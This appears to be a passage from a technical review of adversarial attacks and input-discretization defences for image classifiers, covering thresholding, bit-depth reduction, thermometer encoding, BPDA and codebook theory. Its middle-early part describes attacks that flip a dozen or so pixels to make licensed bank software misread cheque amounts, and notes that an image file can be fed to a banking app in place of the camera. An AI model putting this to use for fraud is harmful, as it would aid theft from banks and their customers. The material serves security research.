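On binarized MNIST, one network tested by Balkanski and colleagues was 99.0% accurate. The basic attack fooled it on 80% of the tested images by flipping at most seven of the 784 pixels, and SCAR needed only slightly more flips. With a threshold at 0.5 in front of it, this network would have a robust accuracy of 99.0% on these exactly binary images for any sup-norm budget below 0.5. It would still fail on most images at an ℓ2 budget of 1.33, which is enough to push seven pixels across the threshold. These results suggest that the median of 11 pixel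 changes reported for the binarized network of Schott and colleagues is too high. That figure came mainly from the Pointwise Attack, which needed more flips than SCAR in the tests by Balkanski and colleagues.

Printed text was no safer. Flipping a single pixel made Tesseract, a widely used open-source program for reading print, misread about half of 100 four-letter words as other English words. The choice of pixel matters a great deal. For the word "idle", most single flips made the program more confident in the correct reading, so random flips would rarely have worked.

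Cheques were harder to attack because the software reads the amount in both figures and words and flags the cheque if the two disagree. An attacker has to make both readings wrong in the same way. Balkanski and colleagues licensed software from suppliers to major US banks and succeeded on 19 of 111 cheques. In one case, the software read a cheque for $401 as $701. Where the attack succeeded and the software was confident in the wrong amount, an average of about 12 pixels were flipped in the figures and 15 in the words, in images about 1,000 pixels wide. The attack needed more than 10,000 queries per cheque, which would be slow and expensive against a live service.

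The attack edits the digital image, and the paper does not show that it survives printing and photographing. Balkanski and colleagues point out that a fraudster could skip both steps by feeding an image file to the banking app in place of the phone's camera input. *Counterfeit Answers* (2025), on systems that answer questions about document images, makes a similar assumption. Its attacker alters the document before uploading it, so encryption and integrity checks only guarantee that the altered version arrives intact. That attack uses gradients to adjust pixel values and is not specific to binary inputs, so it provides little evidence about thresholding.

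Coutinho and colleagues more recently attacked WiSARD classifiers, which always binarize their inputs. Their attack picks pixels at random and moves each just across a cut-off. It keeps moves that shrink the correct class's lead and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. With one cut-off per pixel and an ℓ2 budget of 3, enough to move 36 black pixels across the cut-off, the attack fooled the classifier on 60.2% of the images it had originally classified correctly.

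With four cut-offs, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the attack's success rate was 89.6%. A black pixel then needs to rise by only 0.2 to change one of its bits, so a perturbation of Euclidean length 3 can make 225 such changes. Random noise of the same length lowered this classifier's accuracy only from 94.8% to 93.8%, because noise spread over the whole image moves a typical pixel by about 0.1, which is rarely enough to cross a cut-off.

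After thresholding, robustness to flipped pixels depends on the classifier. Balkanski and colleagues prove that a linear classifier exists for which at least one image in every class withstands a number of flips proportional to the number of pixels. For ten classes and 784 pixels, their formula gives about 165 flips. The guarantee for typical images is much weaker. In a second construction, with two classes, a random image of d pixels withstands at least √d/8 flips on average, or 3.5 for 784 pixels.

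### Defending against one stated threat

Schott and colleagues concluded that the network of Mądry and colleagues "overfits" the sup-norm. Tramèr and Boneh call such criticism "somewhat unfair", because the network does what it was trained to do, and their theorem suggests that the weakness in other norms may be unavoidable. The same argument applies to thresholding, since a designer who claims robustness to sup-norm changes of 0.3 makes no claim about flipped pixels. Mądry and colleagues explicitly left broader notions of similarity to future research.

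This is a good reply for the sup-norm results. It does not support the separate claim that the network also had "significant resistance" to ℓ2 changes, because that claim was based on an attack that gradient masking had disabled.

Real attackers may not keep to the sup-norm. The norm is a convenient stand-in for changes that people overlook, but people can also overlook a dozen altered edge pixels on a cheque. An attacker who knows that the software binarizes its input has no reason to spread small changes over the whole image. A high sup-norm score is therefore weak evidence that cheque readers and similar systems are secure.

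A designer also cannot rely on combining a model for each threat. Tramèr and Boneh note that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one kind of change, may be robust to neither. They argue from their 52.4% result that MNIST remains a useful benchmark as long as the tests cover several norms, although some researchers had dismissed it as too easy because thresholding works so well on it.

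## Bit-depth reduction and thermometer encoding on natural images

Reducing a photograph to pure black and white values removes much of what a classifier needs, so defences for photographs usually keep more levels. Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. Thermometer encoding replaces each value with several bits, each showing whether the value is above a particular cut-off. Both did well in early tests, where the attacker either ignored the defence or used a weak attack on it. Against stronger attacks, neither added much to what adversarial training achieves.

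### Rounding to a few levels

For a colour value x between 0 and 1, rounding to k evenly spaced levels gives

T(x) = ⌊(k − 1)x + 0.5⌋ / (k − 1)

where ⌊ ⌋ stands for rounding down. With b bits per colour value, k = 2ᵇ, so three bits give 8 levels and the usual eight bits give 256. With k = 2, the formula is simply a threshold at 0.5.

Like thresholding, rounding removes some changes and enlarges others. Suppose k = 8, so that neighbouring levels are 1/7 apart, and the attacker has the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. A value of 0.29 rounds to 2/7, and no change within the budget alters that. A value of 0.33 also rounds to 2/7, but the attacker can raise it to 0.361, which rounds to 3/7. The classifier then receives a change of 1/7, or about 0.143, which is more than four times the change the attacker made.

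### Feature squeezing as a detector

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) used rounding mainly to detect attacks. Its detector runs the same classifier on the input image and a rounded copy, then adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities to get a score between 0 and 2. If the classifier gives 90% to "cat" and 10% to "dog" for the input, but 20% and 80% for the rounded copy, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. A high score suggests that the input contained a carefully tuned change that rounding disturbed.

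The system rejects an image if its score exceeds a limit. Xu and colleagues set this limit so that the system would reject at most 5% of legitimate images. They combined rounding with two kinds of smoothing and used whichever gave the highest score. The best combinations detected 98.2% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet.

On CIFAR-10, rounding to four bits, the best bit depth, detected 44.6% of the successful attacks by itself, whereas a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood, detected 83.6%. One-bit rounding detected only 1.3%, because it changed the predictions for ordinary photographs so much that the limit on allowed change had to be 1.9997 out of a possible 2 to keep false alarms below 5%. On MNIST, where one-bit rounding hardly changes a clean prediction, the limit was 0.0005 and the detection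 rate was 90.3%.

Xu and colleagues also measured the classifier's accuracy after four-bit rounding. They ran each attack on 100 correctly classified images per dataset. The attacks included the fast gradient sign method, an iterative version of it that is essentially PGD without a random start, and the Carlini–Wagner attacks, which search for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.

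| Attack | CIFAR-10, no rounding | CIFAR-10, 4 bits | ImageNet, no rounding | ImageNet, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.84% | 93.11% | 69.70% | 68.00% |
| Fast gradient sign | 15% | 21% | 1% | 5% |
| Iterative sign | 8% | 29% | 0% | 4% |
| Carlini–Wagner, sup-norm | 0% | 69% | 0% | 66% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | 0% | 84% | 10% | 84% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ0 | 0% | 7% | 0% | 38% |

The attacker in these tests did not know about the rounding, yet rounding did little against the two sign-based attacks, whose budgets were only about 1/255 to 4/255. It did far better against the Carlini–Wagner sup-norm and ℓ2 attacks, probably because rounding easily disrupts a change that is only just large enough to fool the network. An attacker who knows about the rounding has no reason to keep the change that small.

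Xu and colleagues did not propose rounding alone as a defence because an attacker can exploit the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.5, for example, an attacker can set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51, making an image that looks uniformly grey but rounds to any black-and-white picture the attacker chooses. Their detector would easily catch this image, since the classifier is also run on the grey original. They could not guarantee that the detector would catch every attacker who adapts to it, and left that question to further research.

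### Rounding ImageNet photographs

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tried five ways of cleaning an ImageNet photograph before classifying it: cropping and rescaling, rounding to three bits, JPEG compression, total variance minimization and image quilting. Total variance minimization keeps a random selection of pixels and reconstructs the smoothest image that fits them. Image quilting rebuilds the photograph from small patches of clean images.

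They tested the transformations under three conditions. In the first, the attacker targeted an ordinary network, and the same network then classified the transformed images. In the second, the attacker still targeted the ordinary network, but a new network trained on transformed images classified them. This retraining made all the transformations much more effective. In the third, the attacker had access to the retrained network but did not know that its inputs were transformed.

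In the third condition, the hardest, Guo and colleagues found that bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression were weak defences. With cropping, total variance minimization and quilting, the retrained networks classified up to 50% of attacked images correctly. The paper also reports eliminating 60% of grey-box attacks and 90% of black-box attacks, but those figures are for its best defences and are not evidence that bit-depth reduction works.

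Guo and colleagues argued that a strong transformation should be random as well as hard to differentiate. Rounding always gives the same result for the same image, while the two methods they favoured make random choices. But the attacker did not compute gradients through the transformation in any of the three conditions.

### A row of bits for every pixel

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, also divided colour values into separate levels, but gave the network each value as a row of bits instead of one rounded number. With ten levels, the cut-offs are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and each bit is 1 if the value exceeds its cut-off. A value of 0.33 exceeds the first three, so its code is 1110000000.

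The simpler alternative is one-hot encoding, which has a single 1 in the position of the level that contains the value:

| Value | One-hot code | Thermometer code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0001000000 | 1110000000 |
| 0.38 | 0001000000 | 1110000000 |
| 0.43 | 0000100000 | 1111000000 |
| 0.92 | 0000000001 | 1111111110 |

In one-hot code, any two levels differ in two bits, so 0.33 is as far from 0.43 as from 0.92. In thermometer code, 0.33 differs from 0.43 in one bit and from 0.92 in six, so the code preserves the order of the levels. The 2017 workshop version of *Thermometer Encoding* swaps the zeros and ones, so 0.33 becomes 0001111111, but this carries the same information.

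Thermometer encoding was motivated by a 2014 hypothesis from Goodfellow and colleagues that trained neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave almost linearly. In a linear classifier, thousands of tiny coordinated changes to the input add up to a large change in the score, as in the Bernoulli model. A strongly nonlinear step at the input might break this behaviour.

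A rounded value still enters the first layer as one number with one weight, so the layer's response to it is a staircase with equal steps that stays close to a straight line. A thermometer code has a separate weight for each bit, so training can choose the height of every step. Training could make most steps very small and put nearly all of the rise in one step, which would amount to a learned threshold.

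On MNIST, *Thermometer Encoding* reports that, after adversarial training at a budget of 0.3, changes of up to 0.3 to a pixel of 0 or 1 had barely any effect on the network's input. The encoding does not have to discard information to achieve this. With 256 levels, it would preserve every detail of the original image, whereas rounding to 256 levels would have no effect. Using 16 levels increased the number of weights in the CIFAR-10 network by only 0.08%.

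### Training against LS-PGA

Adversarial training needs an attack, but ordinary PGD cannot compute a gradient through the encoding. *Thermometer Encoding* mainly uses logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), which works on the codes instead of the pixels.

For each colour value, the attack lists the levels reachable within the budget. A value of 0.33 with a budget of 8/255 can end up anywhere between 0.299 and 0.361, so with ten levels its code can be 1100000000 or 1110000000. The attack gives each reachable level a random score, converts the scores into probabilities, and feeds the network a blend of the codes weighted by those probabilities. If the two levels have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, the blend is 1, 1, 0.7 and seven zeros.

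A blend varies smoothly with the scores, so the attack can compute a gradient and adjust the scores to raise the loss. It repeats this while making the probabilities more extreme, so the blends get closer to real codes. At the end, it picks the highest-scoring level for each value. On CIFAR-10, the attack took seven steps.

These are the reported accuracies at ε = 0.031, with 16 levels wherever the input was rounded or encoded:

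| Input | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 94.29% | 1.66% | 87.67% | 41.78% |
| Rounded | 93.49% | 3.57% | 85.75% | 42.09% |
| One-hot | 93.26% | 53.11% | 88.67% | 67.83% |
| Thermometer | 94.22% | 50.50% | 89.88% | 79.16% |

Buckman and colleagues presented the last figure as a rise in the best known accuracy under attack, from Mądry and colleagues' 50.00% to 79.16%. In Buckman and colleagues' own measurements the gain was larger, because their copy of the Mądry network reached only 41.78%.

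The results for rounded inputs should have raised doubts. Rounding to 16 levels preserves essentially the same information as encoding 16 levels, and gives the attacker much the same choice of levels. Yet a network adversarially trained on rounded inputs was no more robust than one trained on plain inputs, while the thermometer network was 37 points better. Either the thermometer network had learned to use the extra freedom of its encoding remarkably well, or LS-PGA was a much weaker attack than PGD.

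### Warnings from transferred attacks

An attacker without access to a network can make adversarial examples for a different one and hope that they also fool the first. If such attacks do more damage than a direct attack on the network, gradient masking is the likely reason.

Adversarial images made for an adversarially trained network without thermometer encoding reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained thermometer network to about 67%, while LS-PGA, with full access to the thermometer network, reduced it only to about 80%. Athalye and colleagues later cited this gap as a sign of shattered gradients.

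The results for other numbers of levels show the same problem in more detail. The last column gives accuracy on images made for the plain adversarially trained network:

| Thermometer levels | Clean | LS-PGA | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.47% | 61.88% | 72.96% |
| 8 | 85.17% | 67.23% | 71.11% |
| 16 | 89.88% | 79.16% | 67.96% |
| 32 | 90.30% | 72.91% | 59.32% |
| 64 | 89.95% | 69.37% | 51.82% |

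With four or eight levels, the direct attack did more damage than the transferred attack, as it should, but from 16 levels upwards the transferred attack did more. Accuracy under the transferred attack falls steadily as the number of levels increases, which makes sense because finer levels give an attacker more cut-offs to cross. Under LS-PGA, accuracy peaks at 16 levels, where it reaches the headline figure of 79.16%, and there is no obvious reason for the peak.

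The gap between accuracy under direct attack and accuracy on transferred images was widest on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, at a budget of 0.047. The adversarially trained thermometer network kept 94.77% accuracy under LS-PGA, a direct attack, but only 48.67% on transferred images. The plain network had a smaller gap, with 59.63% under direct attack and 46.77% on transferred images, so the direct attacks in that test were probably too weak for both networks.

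### Attacking through the preprocessing

Let g be the preprocessing and f the network that receives its output. BPDA computes f(g(x)) with the real rounding or encoding in the forward pass, and replaces g with a smooth approximation only in the backward pass, when it computes the gradient.

For bit-depth reduction, BPDA can use the identity function as the substitute, because a rounded image is close to the original. The attack then treats the slope of the rounding as 1 instead of 0, and applies the gradient of f at the rounded image to the original pixels. Each step is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than plain PGD, but the errors matter less over many steps.

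To attack thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each bit's sudden jump with a ramp that starts at the same cut-off, but only in the backward pass. With ten levels, a value of 0.33 lies on the first three ramps, so its gradient is the sum of the network's gradients with respect to the first three bits. The simpler method of using the ramps in both the forward and backward passes made the attack many times less effective, because its gradients were no longer based on the real network's responses.

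The results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 were:

| Network | Accuracy under LS-PGA | Accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer, ordinary training | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer, adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

Without adversarial training, the thermometer network kept 1% accuracy even at half the budget, so the encoding gave no measurable benefit. With adversarial training, it kept 30%, but the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which takes plain pixels, kept 47%, so the combination was worse than adversarial training alone.

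Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the attack used in training. A network trained only against LS-PGA learns to resist that attack and cannot adapt to a stronger one afterwards. The 30% figure is therefore weak evidence that the encoding itself does harm, because a network trained against BPDA might have matched ordinary adversarial training.

For the defences of Guo and colleagues, the attack again used the identity function in place of rounding and JPEG compression. For random transformations, it also averaged the gradient over many random draws. Athalye and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target. The attack produced the target label every time, and accuracy under the strongest defence fell to 0%. The changes were no larger than the smallest that Guo and colleagues had considered, about 1% of the image's Euclidean length.

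This does not contradict the original measurements, which Athalye and colleagues reproduced. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, the attackers did not know the transformation, and Athalye and colleagues accept that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who lacks its exact details. Plain rounding has few details to keep secret, since an attacker needs to know only the number of levels.

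The two defences were part of a wider pattern. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, that claimed without proof to withstand an attacker with full access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and their new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

### What rounding still adds under a better attack

A score of 0% might suggest that discretization does nothing on photographs. Chen and colleagues, who had tested two-level rounding on digits and clothing, also varied the number of levels on three collections of photographs, and their results are less extreme. They used BPDA with a closer substitute than the identity function. For a value x and levels c₁ to cₖ, it is

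g(x) = Σₜ cₜ·exp(−α|x − cₜ|) / Σₜ exp(−α|x − cₜ|)

The function g averages all the levels, giving nearby ones more weight. As α grows, the average approaches the nearest level, so g approaches the rounding function. A moderate α keeps the slope usable.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results after retraining on rounded images. The first row is the original network without rounding. All attacks used 40 steps, with a budget of 2/255 for networks with ordinary training and 8/255 for those with adversarial training.

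| Levels | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, ε = 2/255 | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 95.01% | 4.20% | 87.25% | 45.50% |
| 32 | 94.81% | 6.10% | 87.60% | 47.13% |
| 16 | 94.22% | 13.84% | 87.65% | 47.18% |
| 8 | 92.27% | 28.13% | 87.24% | 46.89% |
| 2 | 80.38% | 46.44% | 78.35% | 38.32% |

Rounding to two levels raised the robust accuracy of networks with ordinary training from 4.20% to 46.44%, but lowered their clean accuracy by nearly 15 points. These figures are compatible with the 0% for thermometer encoding, because two levels are far coarser than 16 and the attack budget here was a quarter as large.

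Adversarial training works much better, however. The adversarially trained network without rounding kept 45.50% accuracy at four times the budget, so its accuracy at 2/255 must be at least that high. Its clean accuracy was also almost seven points higher. Someone who can use adversarial training therefore has no reason to choose two-level rounding instead.

Adding input rounding to adversarial training helped little. With 8 to 32 levels, robust accuracy rose from 45.50% to about 47%. Some of that gain may reflect a weaker attack, because BPDA uses approximate gradients while PGD on the unrounded network uses exact ones. With two levels, robust accuracy fell to 38.32%.

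These results also help explain why thermometer encoding failed. Placing a 16-level rounding step in front of the network of Mądry and colleagues, without retraining, left 47.11% robust accuracy. Discretization alone does not seem to damage an adversarially trained network, which supports the view that the thermometer network fell to 30% because LS-PGA was a poor attack to train against.

### Traffic signs and ImageNet

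GTSRB contains photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign. Chen and colleagues left out the darkest images and used a perturbation budget of 8/255 throughout. For a network with ordinary training, retraining on images rounded to eight levels raised robust accuracy from 7.83% to 18.47% and lowered clean accuracy by only two points. Two levels raised robust accuracy to 29.60% but cut clean accuracy from 97.35% to 68.70%. The adversarially trained network started at 74.34% robust accuracy, and rounding raised this to at most 76.65%, with 16 levels.

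On traffic signs, rounding added about two points to the gain from adversarial training, roughly the same as on CIFAR-10, even though the signs' few flat colours and bold shapes might seem better suited to rounding than CIFAR-10's more complex subjects.

The ImageNet results are harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues tested the ordinarily trained network with a single-step attack, using a budget of 1/255. Rounding to eight levels raised accuracy under attack from 27.50% to 30.80% but lowered clean accuracy from 94.50% to 88.10%. A one-step attack is a poor test of the network with or without rounding. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, an iterative attack with about the same budget reduced another ImageNet network's accuracy to zero.

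The attack on the adversarially trained ImageNet network used ten steps and a budget of 4/255. Rounding to eight levels raised the network's accuracy under attack from 5.20% to 12.90% and lowered its clean accuracy from 96.40% to 94.00%. In relative terms, this is the largest gain from rounding for any adversarially trained network in these tests. But BPDA needs more steps than PGD, and ten is few, so the true gain may well be smaller.

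### A later claim of 79% without adversarial training

More optimistic results appeared after BPDA. Panda, Chakraborty and Roy (2019), in *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on two-bit images. They divided the 0-to-255 scale into four bands of 64 and replaced each value with the middle of its band (32, 96, 160 or 224). Unlike Xu and colleagues, they used the rounded images in training as well as testing.

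The network reached about 82% accuracy on clean images, compared with 88.9% for eight-bit images. Under attack, its accuracy was about 79% at budgets of both 8/255 and 16/255 without adversarial training. With adversarial training, its accuracy was 82.7% at both budgets and 83.1% on clean images. If these were true robust accuracies, they would far exceed the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training at 8/255.

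The attack was the single-step fast gradient sign method. Panda and colleagues describe the attacker as having full access, including knowledge of the rounding, but full access helps little if the attack computes only one gradient. When a value crosses a cut-off, the network's input jumps by 64 brightness levels. The gradient at the original image is a poor predictor of the effect of jumps this large, and a one-step attack doesn't recompute the gradient after changing the image.

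These figures suggest that the attack was failing. If colour values were spread evenly over the scale, about 19% of them would lie within 8 of a cut-off, and about 38% within 16. Doubling the budget should therefore give an attacker twice as many values to flip, but accuracy stayed at 79%. Athalye and colleagues list an attack's failure to improve with a larger budget among the signs of masked gradients.

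Experiments by Chen and colleagues provide a rough comparison. At a budget of only 2/255, their networks with ordinary training kept 46.44% accuracy with two levels and 28.13% with eight. Accuracy with four levels would presumably be between these figures, and lower still at 8/255. The networks were different, so the comparison cannot give an exact figure for the two-bit network, but a drop from 79% to well below 50% under a 40-step BPDA attack would be unsurprising.

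## Why photographs do not yield to discretization

The colour values of a photograph are spread across the whole scale, so many of them are close to any threshold a defender picks. If the values are evenly spread, rounding does not reduce the average change an attacker can cause. Digits are easier to protect because nearly all their pixels are close to black or white. This explains much of the contrast between MNIST and CIFAR-10, although the features that distinguish the classes also matter.

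### The average shift stays at ε

Suppose a colour value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the defender rounds it to k evenly spaced levels. The levels are 1/(k − 1) apart, and there are k − 1 boundaries halfway between them. An attacker who wants to raise the value can change the rounded result only if the value lies within ε below a boundary. These strips of width ε cover a share (k − 1)ε of the scale, and a value that crosses a boundary jumps by 1/(k − 1). The average rise is therefore

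(k − 1)ε × 1/(k − 1) = ε

The number of levels cancels out. Without rounding, the attacker could raise every value by ε, except the few already too close to 1. The same calculation works for lowering a value. It is exact when ε is at most half the distance between adjacent levels, and nearly right for somewhat larger ε.

These are the results for the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, with the 3,072 values of one image:

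| Levels | Share that can cross in a chosen direction | Values per image | Jump | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1% | 96 | 1 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 9.4% | 289 | 0.333 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 22% | 675 | 0.143 | 0.031 |
| 16 | 47% | 1,446 | 0.067 | 0.031 |
| No rounding | nearly 100% | 3,072 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

For a linear classifier, the damage depends largely on the average shift. An attack on unrounded inputs lowers the score by up to ε‖w‖₁, and rounding leaves this unchanged on average unless the large weights belong to values far from a rounding boundary. Rounding concentrates the change in fewer values, so with eight levels, the Euclidean length of the change that reaches the classifier rises from about 1.7 to 3.7.

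Deep networks are not linear, and they may tolerate a few large jumps better or worse than many small coordinated ones. We therefore can't use the calculation to predict a network's robust accuracy. Two-level rounding did make ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks more robust at a small perturbation budget, but it greatly reduced their clean accuracy.

If the values are not evenly spread, the average shift is roughly

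ε × (average density of values at the boundaries)

where a density of 1 means evenly spread. On MNIST, if about a tenth of the pixels are spread over the range from 0.1 to 0.9, the density at 0.5 is about 0.125. A budget of 0.3 then produces an average shift of only 0.04 after thresholding, whereas without the threshold the attacker can brighten every background pixel by the full 0.3. A defender gains from rounding only if the boundaries lie where values are rare. With many evenly spaced boundaries this is hard to arrange, since the densities at the boundaries average close to 1 for any reasonably smooth distribution.

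Thermometer encoding has the same problem. Each of its bits is a threshold, so if values are evenly spread, the attacker can again switch on any given bit with probability ε. On average, that adds 0.47 bits per colour value with 16 levels and almost two with 64. Training can give some bits more weight than others, but a weighted sum of the bits still shifts by an average of ε times the total weight. Concentrating the weight on one threshold helps only if few values lie near it.

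### Two demands on a codebook

Chen and colleagues describe the same difficulty in terms of a codebook, the list of values that a defence rounds pixels to. Its entries, called codewords, can be grey levels or whole colours. A good codebook needs separability, meaning the codewords are far enough apart for an attacked pixel to keep its codeword. It also needs representativity, meaning some classifier can still label the discretized images accurately.

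Images of a single pixel illustrate the conflict between accuracy and robustness. Suppose the scale from 0 to 1 is divided into many narrow intervals that alternate between class 0 and class 1. With far fewer codewords than intervals, each codeword has to stand for pixels of both classes, so no classifier can be accurate. With about as many codewords as intervals, accuracy is possible, but the codewords are so close together that a small change moves a pixel from one codeword to the next.

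Sometimes a better choice of codewords is enough. If the single pixel is near 0.6 for class 0 and near 1 for class 1, rounding to 0 or 1 turns both classes white, while codewords at 0.6 and 1 would keep them apart. One approach is therefore to look for natural clusters in the data and place a codeword in each.

CIFAR-10 does not seem to have such clusters. Its training images contain about four million distinct colours, and when Chen and colleagues plotted samples of them, they found no clear groups. The densest region runs along the line of greys, where the red, green and blue values are equal. An algorithm that selects common colours therefore picks greys, which are close to one another and represent the more vivid colours badly.

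### What well-separated clusters would guarantee

Chen and colleagues also prove that discretization works if clusters exist. In their idealized model, every image starts as a "skeleton" whose pixels all come from a hidden list of k codewords. The codewords are equally common, and any two are at least Γ apart. Each pixel then receives a random error of at most Γ/8. Smaller errors are more likely than larger ones, and σ measures their spread.

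The defender does not know the list of codewords but can estimate it from the most common pixel values in the training images. With high probability, each estimated codeword is within a distance ν of a true one. This distance grows with the noise σ and the number of codewords k, and shrinks with more training pixels. With unlimited data it is σ√(log k).

Proposition 1 assumes that Γ is larger than 16ν. For any attack with a budget of up to 5ν, it guarantees that robust accuracy is at least the classifier's accuracy on skeleton images under worst-case shifts of up to ν in each codeword. To defend against an attack of size 5ν, it is therefore enough for the classifier to tolerate codeword shifts of up to ν.

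The constants come from adding three distances. The noise moves a pixel by at most 2Γ/16 from its true codeword, the attack moves it by less than 5Γ/16, and the estimated codeword is off by less than Γ/16. The total is less than Γ/2, so the pixel is still closer to its own estimated codeword than to any other. The attack therefore does not change the discretized image, and only the errors in the codebook remain. These errors are the same for every image, so a classifier retrained with the codebook can adapt to them.

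For black and white codewords at 0 and 1, Γ is 1. If ν is 0.05, the proposition covers budgets up to 5ν, or 0.25. The same distances show that any budget below 3Γ/8 − ν is safe, which is 0.325 in this example. This wider bound is also positive for a perfect codebook, with ν = 0, where the proposition's limit would be zero.

Even MNIST satisfies these assumptions only roughly, because its grey edge pixels are further from black and white than the model allows. The proposition doesn't apply to CIFAR-10, because that dataset has no separated codewords.

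### Counting the codings within reach

Chen and colleagues measure how far a dataset is from this ideal by counting the discretized images an attacker can produce from one original. They multiply the number of codewords each pixel can reach. The median MNIST image, in which about 47 of the 784 pixels can change, has 2⁴⁷ reachable codings by this measure, although the paper gives the number as 47.

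The codebook for CIFAR-10 has 300 colours. The median image has about 300²⁷⁶ reachable codings, a number with 684 digits. This corresponds to an average of between four and five reachable colours for each of the 1,024 pixels.

The larger codebook explains part of the gap. But even if each colour value were rounded to just two levels, an image with evenly spread values would have about 193 of them within 8/255 of the cut-off, so an attacker could choose among 2¹⁹³ possible codings. That is far more than for MNIST, even though the perturbation budget is only about a tenth of the usual MNIST one.

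Accuracy requires many codewords, which split the attacker's allowed region into many codings. This gives the attacker more codings to choose from but does not prove that any of them fools the classifier, so Chen and colleagues also assume that an ordinarily trained network is extremely fragile, with tiny regions of different labels surrounding almost every image. They argue that, with so many codings, a region with a different label is very likely to lie in a different coding from the original image.

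They present this as an intuition rather than a proof. Their argument relies on a nearby image that the network would mislabel if it received that image directly, but the defended network receives the discretized version, which may lie outside the mislabelled region. They also assume a fixed, fragile network, although retraining on discretized images or on attacks can make it less fragile.

Chen and colleagues found that the defence's success depended heavily on the network. With a codebook of 300 colours and no retraining, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 7.60% accuracy at a budget of 2/255, while the adversarially trained one kept 46.90% at 8/255, even though the larger budget gave the attacker more codings to choose from. They conclude that discretization alone is unlikely to make up for a network's poor robustness, except on the simplest datasets.

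### Fitting the codebook to the images

If evenly spaced levels fall in bad places, a codebook fitted to the training images might do better. Chen and colleagues tried the two methods they had used on digits and clothing, one based on the most common values and the other on k-medoids. On colour images, both methods choose whole colours instead of separate levels for red, green and blue.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results for the first method after retraining on the discretized images. As in the tests of even rounding, the attack was BPDA, with a perturbation budget of 2/255 for ordinary training and 8/255 for adversarial training.

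| Colours in codebook | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.50% | 46.70% | 68.30% | 33.20% |
| 10 | 81.60% | 43.40% | 81.00% | 43.80% |
| 50 | 89.70% | 37.10% | 84.80% | 43.80% |
| 100 | 92.80% | 23.90% | 85.40% | 44.40% |
| 300 | 94.40% | 20.50% | 86.80% | 46.60% |
| No discretization | 95.01% | 4.20% | 87.25% | 45.50% |

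For the ordinarily trained network, every gain in clean accuracy comes with a loss of robustness, as expected from the conflict between the two demands. For the adversarially trained network, adding colours improves both, until they are about the same as without discretization. This network already tolerates small changes, so coarse codewords mainly remove useful information.

The fitted codebooks were no better than even rounding. With ordinary training, rounding red, green and blue to eight levels each gave 92.27% clean accuracy and 28.13% under attack. The fitted codebook with the closest clean accuracy, 92.80%, kept only 23.90% under attack. Fitting with k-medoids did not help either. With 300 colours, the ordinary network reached 17.08% under attack and the adversarially trained one 47.11%. The poor placement of evenly spaced levels was apparently not the main problem.

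### Adding noise before discretizing

A pixel halfway between two codewords is easy to flip because the attacker knows where the boundary is. Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, add random noise to each pixel before assigning it to a codeword. The attacker can then change only the probability of each outcome for a pixel near a boundary. A pixel deep inside a cluster almost always keeps its codeword despite the noise. The method selects the codebook from a noisy sample of the image's pixels, so each image has a different one.

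Their proof uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. The distributions here are those of the processed original and the processed attacked image. For an image of n pixels with q colour values each, and noise of standard deviation σ, the noise alone guarantees

KL ≤ nqε² / 2σ²

Discretization cannot increase this divergence, because processing two distributions in the same way never makes them easier to tell apart. The margin is the probability, over the random noise, that the classifier gives the right label, minus the probability that it gives the most likely wrong label. If the divergence is below half the square of the margin, the right label stays the most probable, and a majority vote over enough runs will return it.

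The guarantee is too weak to be useful on photographs. The margin is at most 1, so the divergence must be below 0.5. For a 299 by 299 ImageNet image and σ = 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, the bound for noise alone is about 131ε², which limits ε to about 0.06 brightness levels. Zhang and Liang report that discretization cuts the bound to about a third, which raises the limit to about 0.1. A typical ImageNet attack can change each pixel by several levels.

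Measured accuracy was much higher than this guarantee. Zhang and Liang attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ten steps of PGD, averaging 100 random gradients at each step. They also tested a smooth variant of the method, which blends nearby codewords instead of choosing one. They generated the adversarial images for both versions by attacking the smooth one.

| Defence | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
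|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Rounding to two bits | 20.4% | 8.7% | 3.4% |
| Noise only | 57.3% | 29.9% | 11.4% |
| Noise and discretization | 56.0% | 46.0% | 29.4% |
| Noise and smooth variant | 60.7% | 48.3% | 28.3% |

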